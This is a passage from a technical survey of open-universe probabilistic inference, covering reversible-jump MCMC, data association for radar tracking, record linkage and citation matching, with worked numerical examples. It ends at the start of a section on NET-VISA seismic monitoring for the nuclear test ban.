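*Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues, 2026) presents a trace-based language that avoids this. Each cluster gets a fresh name, formally a random number between 0 and 1, so two names have zero chance of coinciding. The program keeps the clusters in an unordered collection, and deleting one leaves the others unchanged.

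The drawback is that a trace no longer corresponds to a single run. The program could have generated a set of three names in 3! = 6 orders, and the trace does not record which. Zaiser and colleagues therefore multiply by the number of orders. Without this correction, a trace with four clusters would have a quarter of the weight it should have relative to a trace with three. This method counts the duplicates that BLOG's origin functions prevent.

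Recalculating a trace's probability after a small change can now take constant time, whereas a full recalculation takes time proportional to the number of data points. Zaiser and colleagues also found that Gen, an established language with a similar feature, gave a wrong answer for a simple mixture model without reporting an error, because of a bug in its updates. Their design separates the code that handles probabilities from the code that handles updates, and they prove each part correct.

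### Fast answers without a complete model

Unlike BLOG, the polynomial-time method of Ge and colleagues does not guarantee a single distribution. Its bounds hold for every distribution that satisfies the modeller's constraints.

It works with expected values. If A is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the expected value of A is the statement's probability. A proof consists of rewriting an expression with the help of squares, which cannot be negative. For example, if A and B are both 0 or 1, then

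A − AB = (A − AB)²

The expected value of the left side is therefore at least zero, which proves that "A and B" is no more probable than A. The degree of a proof is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats, so this one has degree 4. For any fixed degree, a program can search for proofs with semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation technique.

Ge and colleagues handle unknown objects by adding a few invented names, as Belle does. These names are interchangeable, so the program can use a single unknown for all expressions that differ only in which invented names they contain. They prove that a contradiction of a given degree exists for infinitely many objects exactly when one exists for the known and invented names alone.

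In one example, the first two people in a love triangle are at war with a probability of at least 0.75, and everyone else is certain to form a love triangle with Antony and Cleopatra. The method gives a probability of at least 0.75 that Octavian is at war with Antony, and the same bound applies to people who have not been listed.

However, the method cannot represent independence. Given only that two coins each come up heads with probability 0.5, it can only bound the probability of two heads between 0 and 0.5. BLOG would assume that the tosses are independent and return 0.25. Users also cannot know in advance which degree a problem will need, and the computation grows quickly as the degree rises. The method is useful when a guaranteed bound matters more than a precise figure that depends on extra assumptions.

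### Languages in use

BLOG now seems to be mainly a reference point for the theory. *BLOG overview*, an introduction to the code from BayesianLogic, the group behind the language, dates from July 2014, and the group's newest listed paper is from 2017. Trace-based languages are more active. Zaiser and colleagues compared their own prototype with Gen, a Julia-based system they chose as the state of the art. In evolutionary biology, BAli-Phy lets researchers write models of family trees with unknown numbers of parameters, as short formulas or Haskell programs.

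## Computing answers when the number of objects can change

If the urn holds at most four balls, only 289 possible worlds fit three blue draws, which is few enough to count. Most open-universe models allow infinitely many worlds, either because the number of objects has no upper limit or because properties such as position can take any real value. Programs therefore usually estimate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits worlds in proportion to their posterior probability. If 30% of the steps are in worlds with five aircraft, the estimated probability of five aircraft is 0.3.

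The standard recipe is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each step, the program proposes a random change to the current world and calculates a ratio:

(posterior of the new world × probability of proposing the way back) ÷ (posterior of the current world × probability of proposing the change)

It accepts the change with probability min(1, ratio) and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run, the walk goes from any world A to any world B as often as from B to A. This condition, called detailed balance, keeps the share of visits to each world proportional to its posterior probability. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels in the ratio, so the program never has to sum over all worlds.

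### Why the usual ratio fails

For real-valued quantities, the ratio uses probability densities, and densities have units. Suppose aircraft fly along a line 100 km long and are equally likely to be anywhere on it. The position of one aircraft has a density of 0.01 per km, and the positions of two have a joint density of 0.0001 per km². Dividing the second by the first gives 0.01, but the same calculation in metres gives 0.00001. In a sampler that used this ratio, switching from kilometres to metres would make a second aircraft a thousand times less acceptable. *Reversible Jump MCMC With No Regrets* (2026) shows that for standard proposals one cannot formulate the detailed balance condition between models of different dimension.

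*Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo computation and Bayesian model determination* (Green, 1995) illustrates the difficulty with a move that replaces two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, by their average θ. If θ is 5, the return move has to produce a pair that averages exactly 5, and two independent random draws have zero probability of doing so. The return move instead draws a single random number u and sets θ₁ = θ + u and θ₂ = θ − u, so that it can undo any averaging move.

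### The reversible-jump method

Green's method generalises this trick to any change of dimension. Hastie and Green (2011), in *Model Choice using Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, set it out in these steps:

1. From the current state x, with parameters θ, choose a type of move m with probability j(x). One type might add an object going forwards and remove one going back.
2. Draw random numbers u from a density g, and calculate the new parameters θ′ from θ and u with a fixed formula. The formula also gives u′, the random numbers that the reverse move would need, with density g′.
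3. Make sure that the formula is smooth and invertible. This requires θ and u together to contain as many numbers as θ′ and u′ together, a condition known as dimension matching.
4. Accept the new state x′ with probability min(1, A), where

A = [p(x′) ÷ p(x)] × [j(x′) ÷ j(x)] × [g′(u′) ÷ g(u)] × |∂(θ′, u′)/∂(θ, u)|

Here p is the posterior density and j(x′) is the probability of attempting the reverse move. The last factor, the Jacobian, measures how much the formula stretches or shrinks volumes. It is 2 for the split into θ + u and θ − u, and one half for the merge. If the reverse move needs no random numbers, g′(u′) is 1.

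A second aircraft contributes a factor with units of density per kilometre to p(x′), and the random number that sets its position contributes another to g(u). These units now cancel in A, so A is the same whether distance is measured in metres or kilometres.

### Adding and removing an object

Suppose the number of aircraft has a Poisson prior with mean λ, and the current world contains k aircraft. A birth adds an aircraft with properties drawn from the prior, and a death removes one chosen uniformly at random. The program attempts births and deaths equally often.

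For a birth, the prior on the number of aircraft contributes λ/(k + 1). The new aircraft's own prior density appears once in p(x′) and once in g(u), so it cancels. A death would pick that particular aircraft with probability 1/(k + 1), but k + 1 aircraft can also be numbered in k + 1 times as many ways as k, and these two factors cancel as well. The Jacobian is 1 because the draw supplies the new values directly. This leaves

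probability of accepting a birth = min(1, LR × λ/(k + 1))

where LR is the likelihood of the data with the new aircraft divided by their likelihood without it. If λ and k are both 4, λ/(k + 1) is 0.8. The program always accepts a birth that makes the data three times as likely, since 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and accepts one that halves their likelihood with probability 0.4. For the corresponding deaths, the ratios are the reciprocals, so it removes the helpful aircraft with probability 0.42 and always removes the harmful one.

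If the calculation left out the number of orderings, the factor would become λ/(k + 1)². With λ = 4 and no data, the sampler's average would be 1.7 aircraft instead of 4. This mistake is easy to catch because a test run without data should reproduce the prior.

A proposal can adjust current values instead of drawing new ones from the prior. Green analysed the dates of serious coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962 with a model in which the accident rate changes an unknown number of times. A model with k changes has k dates and k + 1 rates, so a birth adds two parameters. The proposal draws two random numbers. The first is the date of the new change, and the second is used to split the current rate into two rates whose geometric mean, weighted by the length of each period, equals the current rate. If the new date falls halfway through a period with a rate of 2, the new rates might be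 1 and 4. The data usually support the current rate, so a proposal that keeps it as the average is more likely to be accepted.

The run of 40,000 updates took 45 seconds on a workstation of the time. Among the sampled histories with exactly one change, the most probable date was 25 June 1890. An earlier analysis, which assumed a single change and used numerical integration with slightly different priors, had found 10 March 1890.

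### Splitting and merging clusters

Richardson and Green applied the method to mixtures of normal distributions in *On Bayesian Analysis of Mixtures with an Unknown Number of Components* (1997). Each component has a weight, a mean and a variance, so splitting one component into two requires three extra random numbers. The split preserves the total weight, the overall mean and the overall variance. For example, a component with weight 0.4, mean 10 and standard deviation 2 could become two components, each with weight 0.2 and standard deviation 1.6, with means of 8.8 and 11.2. The program then divides the old component's data points between the two.

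A merge reverses the calculation, but only for components with neighbouring means. If a split would place another component's mean between the two new ones, the program rejects the split, because no merge could undo it. A separate pair of moves creates and deletes components that contain no data points, which leaves the likelihood unchanged.

On three data sets, the sampler accepted between 8% and 14% of proposed splits and merges, which Richardson and Green considered satisfactory. For the velocities of 82 galaxies, the posterior favoured five to seven components. The inferred number of components depends on the priors as well as the data. For acidity measurements from 155 lakes, with a Poisson prior of mean 10 on the number of components, the most probable number rose from 6 to 10 and then fell to 7 as the prior on the component means became narrower. The number also depends on the assumed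 shape of the components, since a single skewed group may need two or three normal components.

Splitting a cluster at random works poorly when clusters overlap, because most random divisions fit the data poorly. *Splitting and Merging Components of a Nonconjugate Dirichlet Process Mixture Model* (Jain and Neal, 2007) describes a method that improves a proposed split through several rounds of reassignment before it is accepted or rejected. The data points then change cluster as a group, whereas moving them one at a time means passing through improbable intermediate states.

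### Sampling only part of a world

The formulas above assume that the program stores every object in the current world. BLOG avoids storing them all by using partial worlds, which contain values only for the variables that the evidence and the query depend on. If an urn holds 1,000 balls and the evidence consists of three draws, the program needs the colours of at most three balls. For each of the other balls, the probabilities of all possible colours add up to 1, so leaving those balls out doesn't change the answer.

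Milch and Russell, in *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* (2006), show how to run MCMC on such descriptions. Their states can also leave interchangeable objects unnumbered. In the urn of 1,000 balls, "the first and third draws picked one ball and the second picked another" covers 999,000 numbered possibilities. Inference in an infinite model takes finite work whenever the evidence and query depend on finitely many variables, as when a weather model covers all future days but the query concerns Thursday. The saving depends on the query, and asking how many of the 1,000 balls are blue would mean including every ball's colour.

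Milch and Russell left the user to write a proposal distribution, which they acknowledged could be a lot of work. If the user didn't write one, BLOG's original engine picked a variable and drew a new value from its distribution given the variables it depends on. The draw ignored any evidence that depended on the chosen variable. Suppose a ball's weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a scale with a standard error of 1 has given a reading of 60. Only about 4% of the proposed weights will fall within 2 units of the reading, and the sampler will reject nearly all the rest.

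### Gibbs sampling when variables can disappear

Gibbs sampling draws a variable's new value from its posterior given all the other variables, so it never rejects a move. For a variable with a few possible values, the program calculates a weight for each value and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. In an open-universe model, changing a value may create or remove other variables, and the ordinary weights are then undefined.

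Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2010), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, give a three-step method for resampling a variable whose value affects which other variables exist. The program first keeps only the variables that will exist whatever the new value is. For each alternative value, it then draws any missing variables from their priors. Finally, it weights the resulting worlds and samples one according to the weights.

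A simplified version of their radar example shows the arithmetic. An aircraft is a helicopter with probability 0.2 and a plane otherwise. Only helicopters have a rotor length, which is short with probability 0.4 and long with probability 0.6. The radar return contains a characteristic flash with probability 0.9 for a short rotor, 0.6 for a long one and 0.1 for a plane. The radar has recorded a flash, and the aircraft in the current world is a plane. To consider a helicopter, the program draws a rotor length, say short, and compares

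helicopter: 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.09

plane: 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.08

It therefore switches to a helicopter with probability 0.53. The divisors are the numbers of unobserved variables in each world, and they correct for the random choice of which variable to update. Over many steps, the share of helicopter worlds converges to the exact posterior probability, 0.64. An older approach would have drawn the rotor length while the aircraft was still a plane. The only possible value would have been "none", which is impossible for a helicopter, so the walk would never have reached one.

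In the full radar model, Arora and colleagues' program got the right answer in under a second, while BLOG's original engine was far from it after 30 seconds. On a medical network of 37 variables, the program's estimates varied less between runs after 2 seconds than the original engine's did after 40. The program did not yet support Gibbs updates for continuous variables, so the entire improvement on an urn model with real-valued weights came from faster code.

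To change the number of aircraft, the program adds or removes aircraft that have no blips (births and deaths). This fails if an aircraft normally produces many blips, because a new aircraft with none is then almost impossible under the model. The program therefore ignores this low probability during an initial phase, so that new aircraft have a chance to acquire blips.

### Compilation and incremental recomputation

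*Swift* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) presents a compiler that turns a BLOG model and a sampling algorithm into a specialised C++ program. The program draws a value only when a calculation needs it, deletes variables that are no longer referenced, and tracks which dependencies a change affects. Across the tests, the compiled programs ran 12 to 326 times as fast as the fastest competing system. The largest gain was on an urn with up to 20 balls and 10 draws, where a million samples took 0.54 seconds instead of 176.

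When Wu and colleagues tested the three optimisations separately, each made the code at most 2.3 times as fast, so most of the gain probably came from no longer interpreting the model at every step. Compilation lets the sampler take more steps per second, but it does not raise the share of proposals that the sampler accepts.

Incremental recomputation instead makes each step cheaper by updating only the parts of the probability that a move affects. Zaiser and colleagues measured the median time per move in their 2026 prototype, with 200 data points for the mixture models and 1,000 for the regression:

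| Move | Incremental | Full recomputation | Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove an empty cluster | 0.24 ms | 2.35 ms | 3.61 ms |
| Move a point between existing clusters | 0.23 ms | 8.76 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Reassign a point in a Dirichlet process mixture | 0.18 ms | 6.64 ms | 5.14 ms |
| Change the parameters of a regression | 5.93 ms | 3.05 ms | 1.77 ms |

The prototype's advantage over Gen is greatest for moves that can create or delete clusters. It performs worse than Gen on simpler moves, and when a move affects every data point, as in the regression, its record-keeping only adds computation. Long programs without loops, made up of many steps that each take little computation, do not benefit either.

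### Recognising and repairing a failed run

A sampler can satisfy every condition above and still give a wrong answer in any run of practical length. Hastie and Green compare two models of the goals scored in 1,040 English football matches. One is a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the other has an extra parameter κ that allows a larger variance. When jumps to the second model proposed values of κ around 0.015, a figure suggested by the data, the sampler gave the Poisson model a posterior probability of 0.708. When the jumps proposed values around 1, which would make the variance about 3.5 times the mean, the sampler accepted none of them. The output of such a run looks stable, but it gives a probability of 1 for whichever model the run started in.

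The simplest check for convergence is to start several runs with different numbers of objects. If one stays at three objects and another at eight, they have not both converged to the posterior. Richardson and Green also plotted the running share of steps spent at each number of components, which should level off. Hastie and Green recommend tracking quantities that keep their meaning when the number changes, such as the model's predictions for the observed data. They warn that passing these tests is weak evidence of convergence in more than about a dozen dimensions.

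When jumps are rare, the proposals are usually poor. *Anchored Reversible Jump Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) attributes rare jumps to unguided proposals, which often land in regions of low probability. Suppose a radar covers a square of 100 km by 100 km, and a new aircraft within 1 km of an unexplained blip would make the data 10,000 times as likely. A position drawn from a uniform prior falls that close about once in 3,200 attempts. If the program proposes positions only within 1 km of the blip, every attempt falls that close. Concentrating the proposal multiplies the acceptance ratio by π/10,000, but with λ = k = 4 the ratio is still 10,000 × 0.8 × π/10,000 ≈ 2.5, so the program accepts every such birth.

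The acceptance rate also depends on the spread of the proposals. In the football example, a spread of 1.5 for the logarithm of κ led to 58% acceptance and a spread of 0.05 to 8%, although both runs reached the right answer. Tuning by hand takes time, so the AutoMix program runs a short pilot for each model, approximates the model's posterior with a mixture of normal distributions and uses that mixture to make proposals. It gave the Poisson model a probability of 0.707, almost the same as the hand-built sampler's. Another remedy, tempering, runs additional chains on flattened versions of the posterior, where jumps are easier, and exchanges states between the chains.

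More recent methods learn the proposals. *Transport Reversible Jump Proposals* (2022) uses maps between each model's posterior and a simple reference distribution, and *A Novel Framework Using Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows to Train Transport Reversible Jump Proposals* (2025) trains neural networks to compute such maps. These networks meet the requirements of the reversible-jump formula because they are invertible and their Jacobians are easy to calculate.

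Some samplers avoid jumps between dimensions. If there are only a few candidate numbers of objects, a program can run an ordinary sampler for each and compare how well the models explain the data. Product-space samplers always store the parameters of every candidate model, so the dimension never changes. They need artificial distributions for the parameters of the models not in use, and Hastie and Green point out that choosing these well is as hard as designing good jumps. Continuous-time birth–death samplers accept every birth and death but weight each state by how long it lasts. According to Hastie and Green, this helps little because long periods without a move replace frequent rejections. NET-VISA, a system for detecting seismic events, uses a heuristic search for the most probable explanation instead of sampling.

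Label switching can ruin a summary even when the sampler works well. Swapping the labels of two components leaves a mixture unchanged, so the same component may be labeled 1 at some steps of a long run and 2 at others. If two equally weighted components have means of 0 and 10 and swap labels half the time, the average mean for each label is 5, where there may be no data.

A common fix for label switching is to number the components in order of some parameter. Richardson and Green tried this on 250 simulated points from two overlapping components with means of 0 and 1. Ordering by variance left the labels switched about half the time. Ordering by mean distinguished the components much more clearly but did not remove the switching completely. They advise trying several orderings after the run, which requires no new sampling. The number of components, the predicted distribution of new data,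 and the probability that two points belong to the same cluster do not depend on the labels, so they need no correction.

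## Deciding which observations come from the same object

When a sampler splits a cluster or adds an aircraft, it changes which observations it assigns to the same object. Data association, used to track aircraft and ships, and record linkage, used to combine files about people, developed as separate fields, but *Unifying Logic and Probability* treats both as the same task of inferring which objects produced a set of unlabelled observations.

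### One blip and three explanations

Suppose a radar is following one aircraft. The program predicts where the aircraft's next blip will appear, with a standard deviation of 1 km in each of two directions. The radar detects an aircraft with probability 0.9. In each sweep, false alarms have a density of 0.001 per square km, and newly detected aircraft have a density of 0.0001 per square km. A single blip appears d km from the prediction.

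The standard weights for the three explanations come from a method that Donald Reid published in 1979. Chong, Mori and Reid review it in the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion's *Special Issue on Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* (2019). Here they are:

known aircraft: 0.9 × exp(−d²/2) ÷ 2π

false alarm: 0.1 × 0.001

new aircraft: 0.1 × 0.0001

The last two weights include a factor of 0.1 because, under those explanations, the radar must have missed the known aircraft. At 2 km the weights are about 0.019, 0.0001 and 0.00001, so the blip belongs to the known aircraft with probability 0.99. At 4 km the first weight falls to 0.00005, and the probabilities become 0.30 for the known aircraft, 0.63 for a false alarm and 0.06 for a new aircraft.

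These figures depend on the density of false alarms, which an engineer has to estimate:

| Assumed false alarms per square km | Known aircraft, blip at 2 km | Known aircraft, blip at 3 km | Known aircraft, blip at 4 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

A blip close to the prediction gets nearly the same match probability in every row. For a blip 4 km away, if an engineer assumes 0.0001 false alarms per square km per sweep when the true rate is 0.01, the program gives a probability of 0.71 to a match that is correct one time in twenty. An error that large is easy to spot over a wide area, since 10,000 square km would produce about 100 false alarms per sweep instead of one. It is harder to spot if the assumed rate is right on average but the true rate is much higher in one place, such as a patch of rough sea.

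The position of a single blip doesn't help distinguish a false alarm from a new aircraft, because either could appear anywhere. A blip far from any known aircraft therefore has only a 0.09 probability of coming from a new aircraft. If another blip appears 1 km away on the next sweep, that probability rises to 0.58. This assumes that a new aircraft's second blip would be distributed around its first with a standard deviation of 3 km, since its speed is unknown.

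### Committing, waiting and averaging

Trackers usually start with gating, which rules out pairing a blip with a track that is too far away. A gate with a radius of 3 km would exclude the aircraft's own blip 1.1% of the time and would contain an average of 0.03 false alarms per sweep.

The nearest-neighbour filter then takes the blips one at a time and gives each to the closest free track. Oh, Russell and Sastry (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Data Association for Multi-Target Tracking*, point out that the result depends on the order. Suppose the predicted positions of aircraft A and B are 0 km and 2 km along a line, and blips appear at 1.1 km and 3 km. If the program starts with the blip at 1.1 km, it gives it to B and leaves A with the one at 3 km. Starting with the other blip produces the opposite matching, which is about 45 times as probable. Global nearest neighbour avoids this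 by choosing the best matching for all the blips together. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy (2026)*, a robotics textbook, the method is fast and works well in relatively unambiguous scenes, but it commits to one matching even when several are plausible.

Reid's method, multiple-hypothesis tracking (MHT), delays deciding which blips come from the same object. The program keeps several complete explanations of all the blips so far. After each new sweep, it extends every explanation in every possible way and uses weights like those above to calculate the probability of each extension. Much of the early interest came from naval ocean surveillance, where reports were so sparse that positions alone often could not distinguish the ships. It made sense to keep the alternatives open until a more distinctive observation arrived.

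The number of explanations soon becomes unmanageable. Two known aircraft and two blips allow seven matchings even if no new aircraft can appear, so ten sweeps allow 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. Programs therefore delete improbable explanations, combine similar ones and treat distant groups of aircraft separately. Track-oriented versions store candidate tracks instead of complete explanations and search for the best compatible set only when someone needs it. With all these shortcuts, a program may delete the true explanation and be unable to return to it when later blips support it. Operators also dislike seeing tracks jump on the screen when a different explanation becomes the most probable.

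Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) averages over the matchings in each sweep. Suppose prediction error and measurement error contribute equally to the 1 km standard deviation. The best estimate of the known aircraft's position would move 2 km towards the blip at 4 km if the blip came from that aircraft, and would not move otherwise. JPDA multiplies 2 km by the probability of 0.30 and moves the estimate 0.6 km. JPDA keeps only one estimate per track, so the amount of computation does not grow from sweep to sweep. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking (2025)* describes it as robust in moderate clutter and computationally efficient, although calculating the exact probabilities for many aircraft and blips in one sweep is NP-hard.

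In *Probabilistic Data Association Avoiding Track Coalescence*, Blom and Bloem (2000) note that JPDA handles false alarms and missed detections very effectively but tends to merge neighbouring tracks. If two aircraft fly side by side and each blip is equally likely to belong to either, averaging moves both estimates to the midpoint, where there is no aircraft.

### Sampling the matchings

Songhwai Oh, Stuart Russell and Shankar Sastry apply the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to the problem. Each state of their sampler divides all the blips from many sweeps into tracks and false alarms. The sampler can create, delete, split, merge, lengthen or shorten tracks, give a track different blips, or swap the later parts of two tracks. Because it can revise matchings from earlier sweeps, it can correct mistakes that a program working on one sweep at a time would keep.

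Oh and colleagues prove that the sampler converges to the exact posterior and that, for a fixed number of aircraft, a simpler version approximates JPDA's probabilities to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. In a test with five predicted positions and 16 blips, the exact calculation took 134 seconds, while 95% of the sampling runs were within 10% of the right answer after 34 seconds. In simulations with crowded aircraft, low detection rates and many false alarms, the sampler was more accurate than MHT and, in one case, 20 times as fast.

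Oh and colleagues generated the simulated aircraft from the same kind of model that their sampler uses, so the comparison does not show how well the sampler works when its assumptions are wrong. Other samplers have done less well. The review in the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion reports that three sampling designs applied to track-oriented MHT converged unimpressively compared with an open-source optimisation package. A running tracker can't keep resampling its entire history, so the online version of Oh and colleagues' sampler uses only recent sweeps and is no longer exact.

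### Treating the aircraft as a random set

Random-finite-set methods start from a probability distribution over the whole set of aircraft, including how many there are, whereas MHT and JPDA start from matchings. The basic unit is a Bernoulli set, which contains one object with probability r and is otherwise empty. Suppose a tracked aircraft exists with probability 0.9, and the radar detects an existing aircraft with probability 0.9. If the radar misses it once, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it exists to 0.47, and a second miss lowers it to 0.08. The Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture (PMBM) filter uses one Bernoulli set for each detected object, a separate Poisson distribution for objects that the radar has never detected, and a mixture over the possible matchings.

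Early filters of this kind estimated where the objects were but not which earlier position belonged to which object. *An Overview of Multi-Object Estimation via Labeled Random Finite Set* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2024) explains how giving each object a permanent label solves this, and reports that one such filter can handle over a million trajectories.

Advocates of random sets had argued that MHT might not be properly Bayesian. *Relationship between Finite Set Statistics and the Multiple Hypothesis Tracker* (Brekke and Chitre, 2018) shows that the two approaches are nearly the same. The random-set solution differs from Reid's method only in how it treats new aircraft, provided that false alarms and new aircraft follow Poisson distributions, aircraft never disappear, and motion and measurements are linear with normally distributed errors.

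This remaining difference affects the 0.0001 figure in the radar example. Brekke and Chitre note that researchers have read Reid's "density of new targets" both as the rate at which aircraft arrive and as the density of aircraft not yet detected. When a radar has been running for a long time with steady arrivals, the number of aircraft it newly detects per sweep equals the number that arrive, so the arrival rate works. On the first sweep, however, every aircraft in the area is still undetected. If there is one per 1,000 square km, the probability that a lone blip is an aircraft is 0.47 instead of 0.09.

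### Trackers in use

The 2019 editorial in the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion calls MHT the leading operational method and says it is at the core of many surveillance systems. Deployed radar trackers are hard to rank because governments and companies restrict what their engineers can publish. Random-set methods are prominent in research, and *OptiPMB (2025)* applies them to 3D object tracking.

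Most published trackers of people in ordinary video still use simpler matching. A neural network finds the people in each frame, and a standard assignment algorithm matches them across frames. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Survey*, tested trackers published between 2016 and 2025 on films of pedestrians, dancers and athletes. A better detector improved results by more than 10%, while a better matching method improved them by less than 5%. Newer networks that learn detection and matching together handled poor detections better but needed much more computation.

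In *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking*, Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025) applied a PMBM filter to pedestrian video. They estimated that their detector found a pedestrian 53% of the time and produced 1.6 false alarms per frame. The filter gave promising results, but the data did not fit the standard model. That model assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame, which seems unlikely in a crowded street. With a constant detection rate of 53%, ten misses in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 1,900, so the filter would soon assign a high probability to the person having left. But a parked van could easily hide a pedestrian for that long.

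### Match weights for records

Record linkage programs compare names, dates and addresses to decide whether two records describe the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard theory in 1969. For each field, let m be the probability that two records agree if they describe the same person, and u the probability that they agree if they describe different people. Agreement adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's match weight, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)).

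Suppose two hospitals compare their patient files:

| Field | m | u | Comparison | Likelihood ratio | Match weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | agrees | 95 | +6.6 |
| Date of birth | 0.95 | 0.0001 | agrees | 9,500 | +13.2 |
| Postcode | 0.8 | 0.001 | differs | 0.2 | −2.3 |

The total weight is 17.5, so this comparison is about 180,000 times as probable if the records describe one person as if they describe two people. In Fellegi and Sunter's scheme, the program links pairs with weights above an upper threshold, rejects pairs with weights below a lower one and leaves the rest for a clerk to review. The hospitals can estimate m and u without a set of known matches by using the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating m and u and estimating which pairs match.

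The probability that a pair with a weight of 17.5 is a match also depends on what fraction of all pairs are true matches. If each hospital has 10,000 patients and 5,000 people appear in both files, one pair in 20,000 is a true match, and the probability that this pair matches is 0.90. If both files and the overlap are 100 times as large, only one pair in two million is a true match, and the same evidence gives a probability of 0.08. Larger files contain more pairs of different people who happen to share a surname and a birthday, just as a higher density of false alarms produces more stray blips near a track.

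Adding the weights also assumes that the fields are independent, and twins violate this assumption. In the smaller files, the calculated odds of a match are about 36,000 to 1 when all three fields agree. Suppose that 50 pairs of twins each share an address, and that in each pair one twin used the first hospital and the other used the second. These pairs add 50 false matches to the roughly 3,600 true matches that agree on all three fields, so the real odds are closer to 72 to 1. A clerk will never see the false matches, because their weights are far above the upper threshold.

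### Grouping citations by the papers behind them

Linking records in pairs can produce contradictions. A program may link record 1 to record 2 and record 2 to record 3, but reject the link between 1 and 3. In *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching* (2003), Pasula, Marthi and colleagues add that the results of greedy linkage depend on the order of the comparisons, and that the method gives no principled way to combine the matched records.

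Bayesian linkage avoids contradictory links by modelling the unknown entities behind the records. In the model of Pasula and colleagues, papers have true titles and authors have true names. Each citation copies these, but may shorten names to initials and change or drop letters or words. The number of papers is unknown. Every possible world assigns each citation to exactly one paper, so the links can't contradict each other.

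Given the number of papers, each is equally likely to be cited under the model. With 1,000 papers, the prior probability that two citations refer to the same one is therefore 0.001, and the evidence from their wording has to outweigh this low prior for a match to be more likely than not. Priors on the number of records per entity can also matter.

Ten citations can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so the program samples groupings with MCMC. It proposes changes only among citations that share enough words, which saves computation, as gating does in radar. The program can also use one citation of a paper to interpret the others more accurately, for example when that citation makes clear where the authors' names end and the title begins.

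The need for something better was plain from CiteSeer, a search engine for scientific papers. In 2002 it listed over 120 distinct books by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who had written one well-known textbook together. Pasula and colleagues tested their model on four sets of 295 to 514 citations, against their own version of CiteSeer's phrase-matching method. The error rate is the percentage of papers whose citations the program failed to group perfectly:

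| Topic of the citations | Phrase matching | Citation model |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 6% | 3% |
| Reinforcement | 21% | 6% |
| Reasoning | 14% | 4% |
| Constraint | 11% | 7% |

On average, the model reduced the error rate from 13% to 5%. But when several citations of Russell and Norvig's textbook contained the same unlikely errors, it grouped them as a separate book. This happened because the model treats errors in different citations as independent, even though people copy citations from one another.

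Suppose five citations have the same misprint in a book's title, and the probability of that misprint is 1 in 1,000 for each citation. If the errors are independent, the probability of all five is 10⁻¹⁵. A second book that really has the misprinted title is then a million times better as an explanation, even if the probability that such a book exists is only one in a billion. But if one person made the error and each of the other four copied it with probability one half, the probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and a single book is the better explanation by about 60,000 to 1. Pasula and colleagues suggest adding a variable for each citation that records which other citation it was copied from.

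### False merges and later analysis

A false split leaves one person with two incomplete records, while a false merge combines two people's records into one. In a hospital, a false merge could lead a doctor to mistake one patient's test results for another's. It can also lead to more false merges, because a record that keeps both patients' addresses can match new records on either one. Separating the patients is difficult unless the hospital has kept the original records.

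Linkage errors also affect statistics computed from the linked data. Suppose a researcher links a file of incomes to a file of medical costs to study how the two are related. If 10% of the links join random strangers, the estimated slope will be about 10% too small. A larger sample will make the researcher more confident in the estimate without correcting the error.

A common way to estimate the size of a hidden population is to compare two independent lists of its members. If each list has 1,000 names and 500 people are on both, the estimate is 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2,000. Wrongly linking 50 more pairs of names lowers the estimate to 1,818, and missing 50 true matches raises it to 2,222. An analyst who treats the single best linkage as fact leaves this uncertainty out of the result.

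With a Bayesian sampler, the analyst can repeat the calculation for many sampled linkages and report the spread along with the ordinary sampling error. If the number of links ranges from 450 to 550, the estimates will range from 2,222 down to 1,818. The spread covers only the uncertainty represented in the linkage model. For example, if the model treats surname, birthday and postcode as independent, nearly every sampled linkage will merge the same pairs of twins, so the spread will not reflect that error.

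## A working system: finding seismic events for the nuclear test ban

Seismic monitoring is data association on a global scale. Earthquakes and explosions send waves through the Earth, and a program has to infer from scattered recordings how many events occurred, where and when, and which signals each produced. NET-VISA does this for the organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Nimar Arora, one of its developers, classifies it as an open-universe probability model in the thesis *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*. All the organisation's analysts have used its results since 2018.

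### The network and the older software

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. When the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, one of the main objections was that violations would be hard to detect.

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations. By the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 were certified, including 155 seismic stations. The others record sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material. All send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna.

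Software compares the average strength of each station's signal over the last few seconds with its average over a longer period, and reports an arrival when the ratio exceeds a threshold. It also estimates the arrival's time, amplitude, direction and slowness. Slowness indicates how steeply the wave came up through the ground, and therefore how far it had travelled. The software reported about 120,000 arrivals in one week of March 2009, while analysts listed 832 events for that week. About 90% of arrivals are false alarms.

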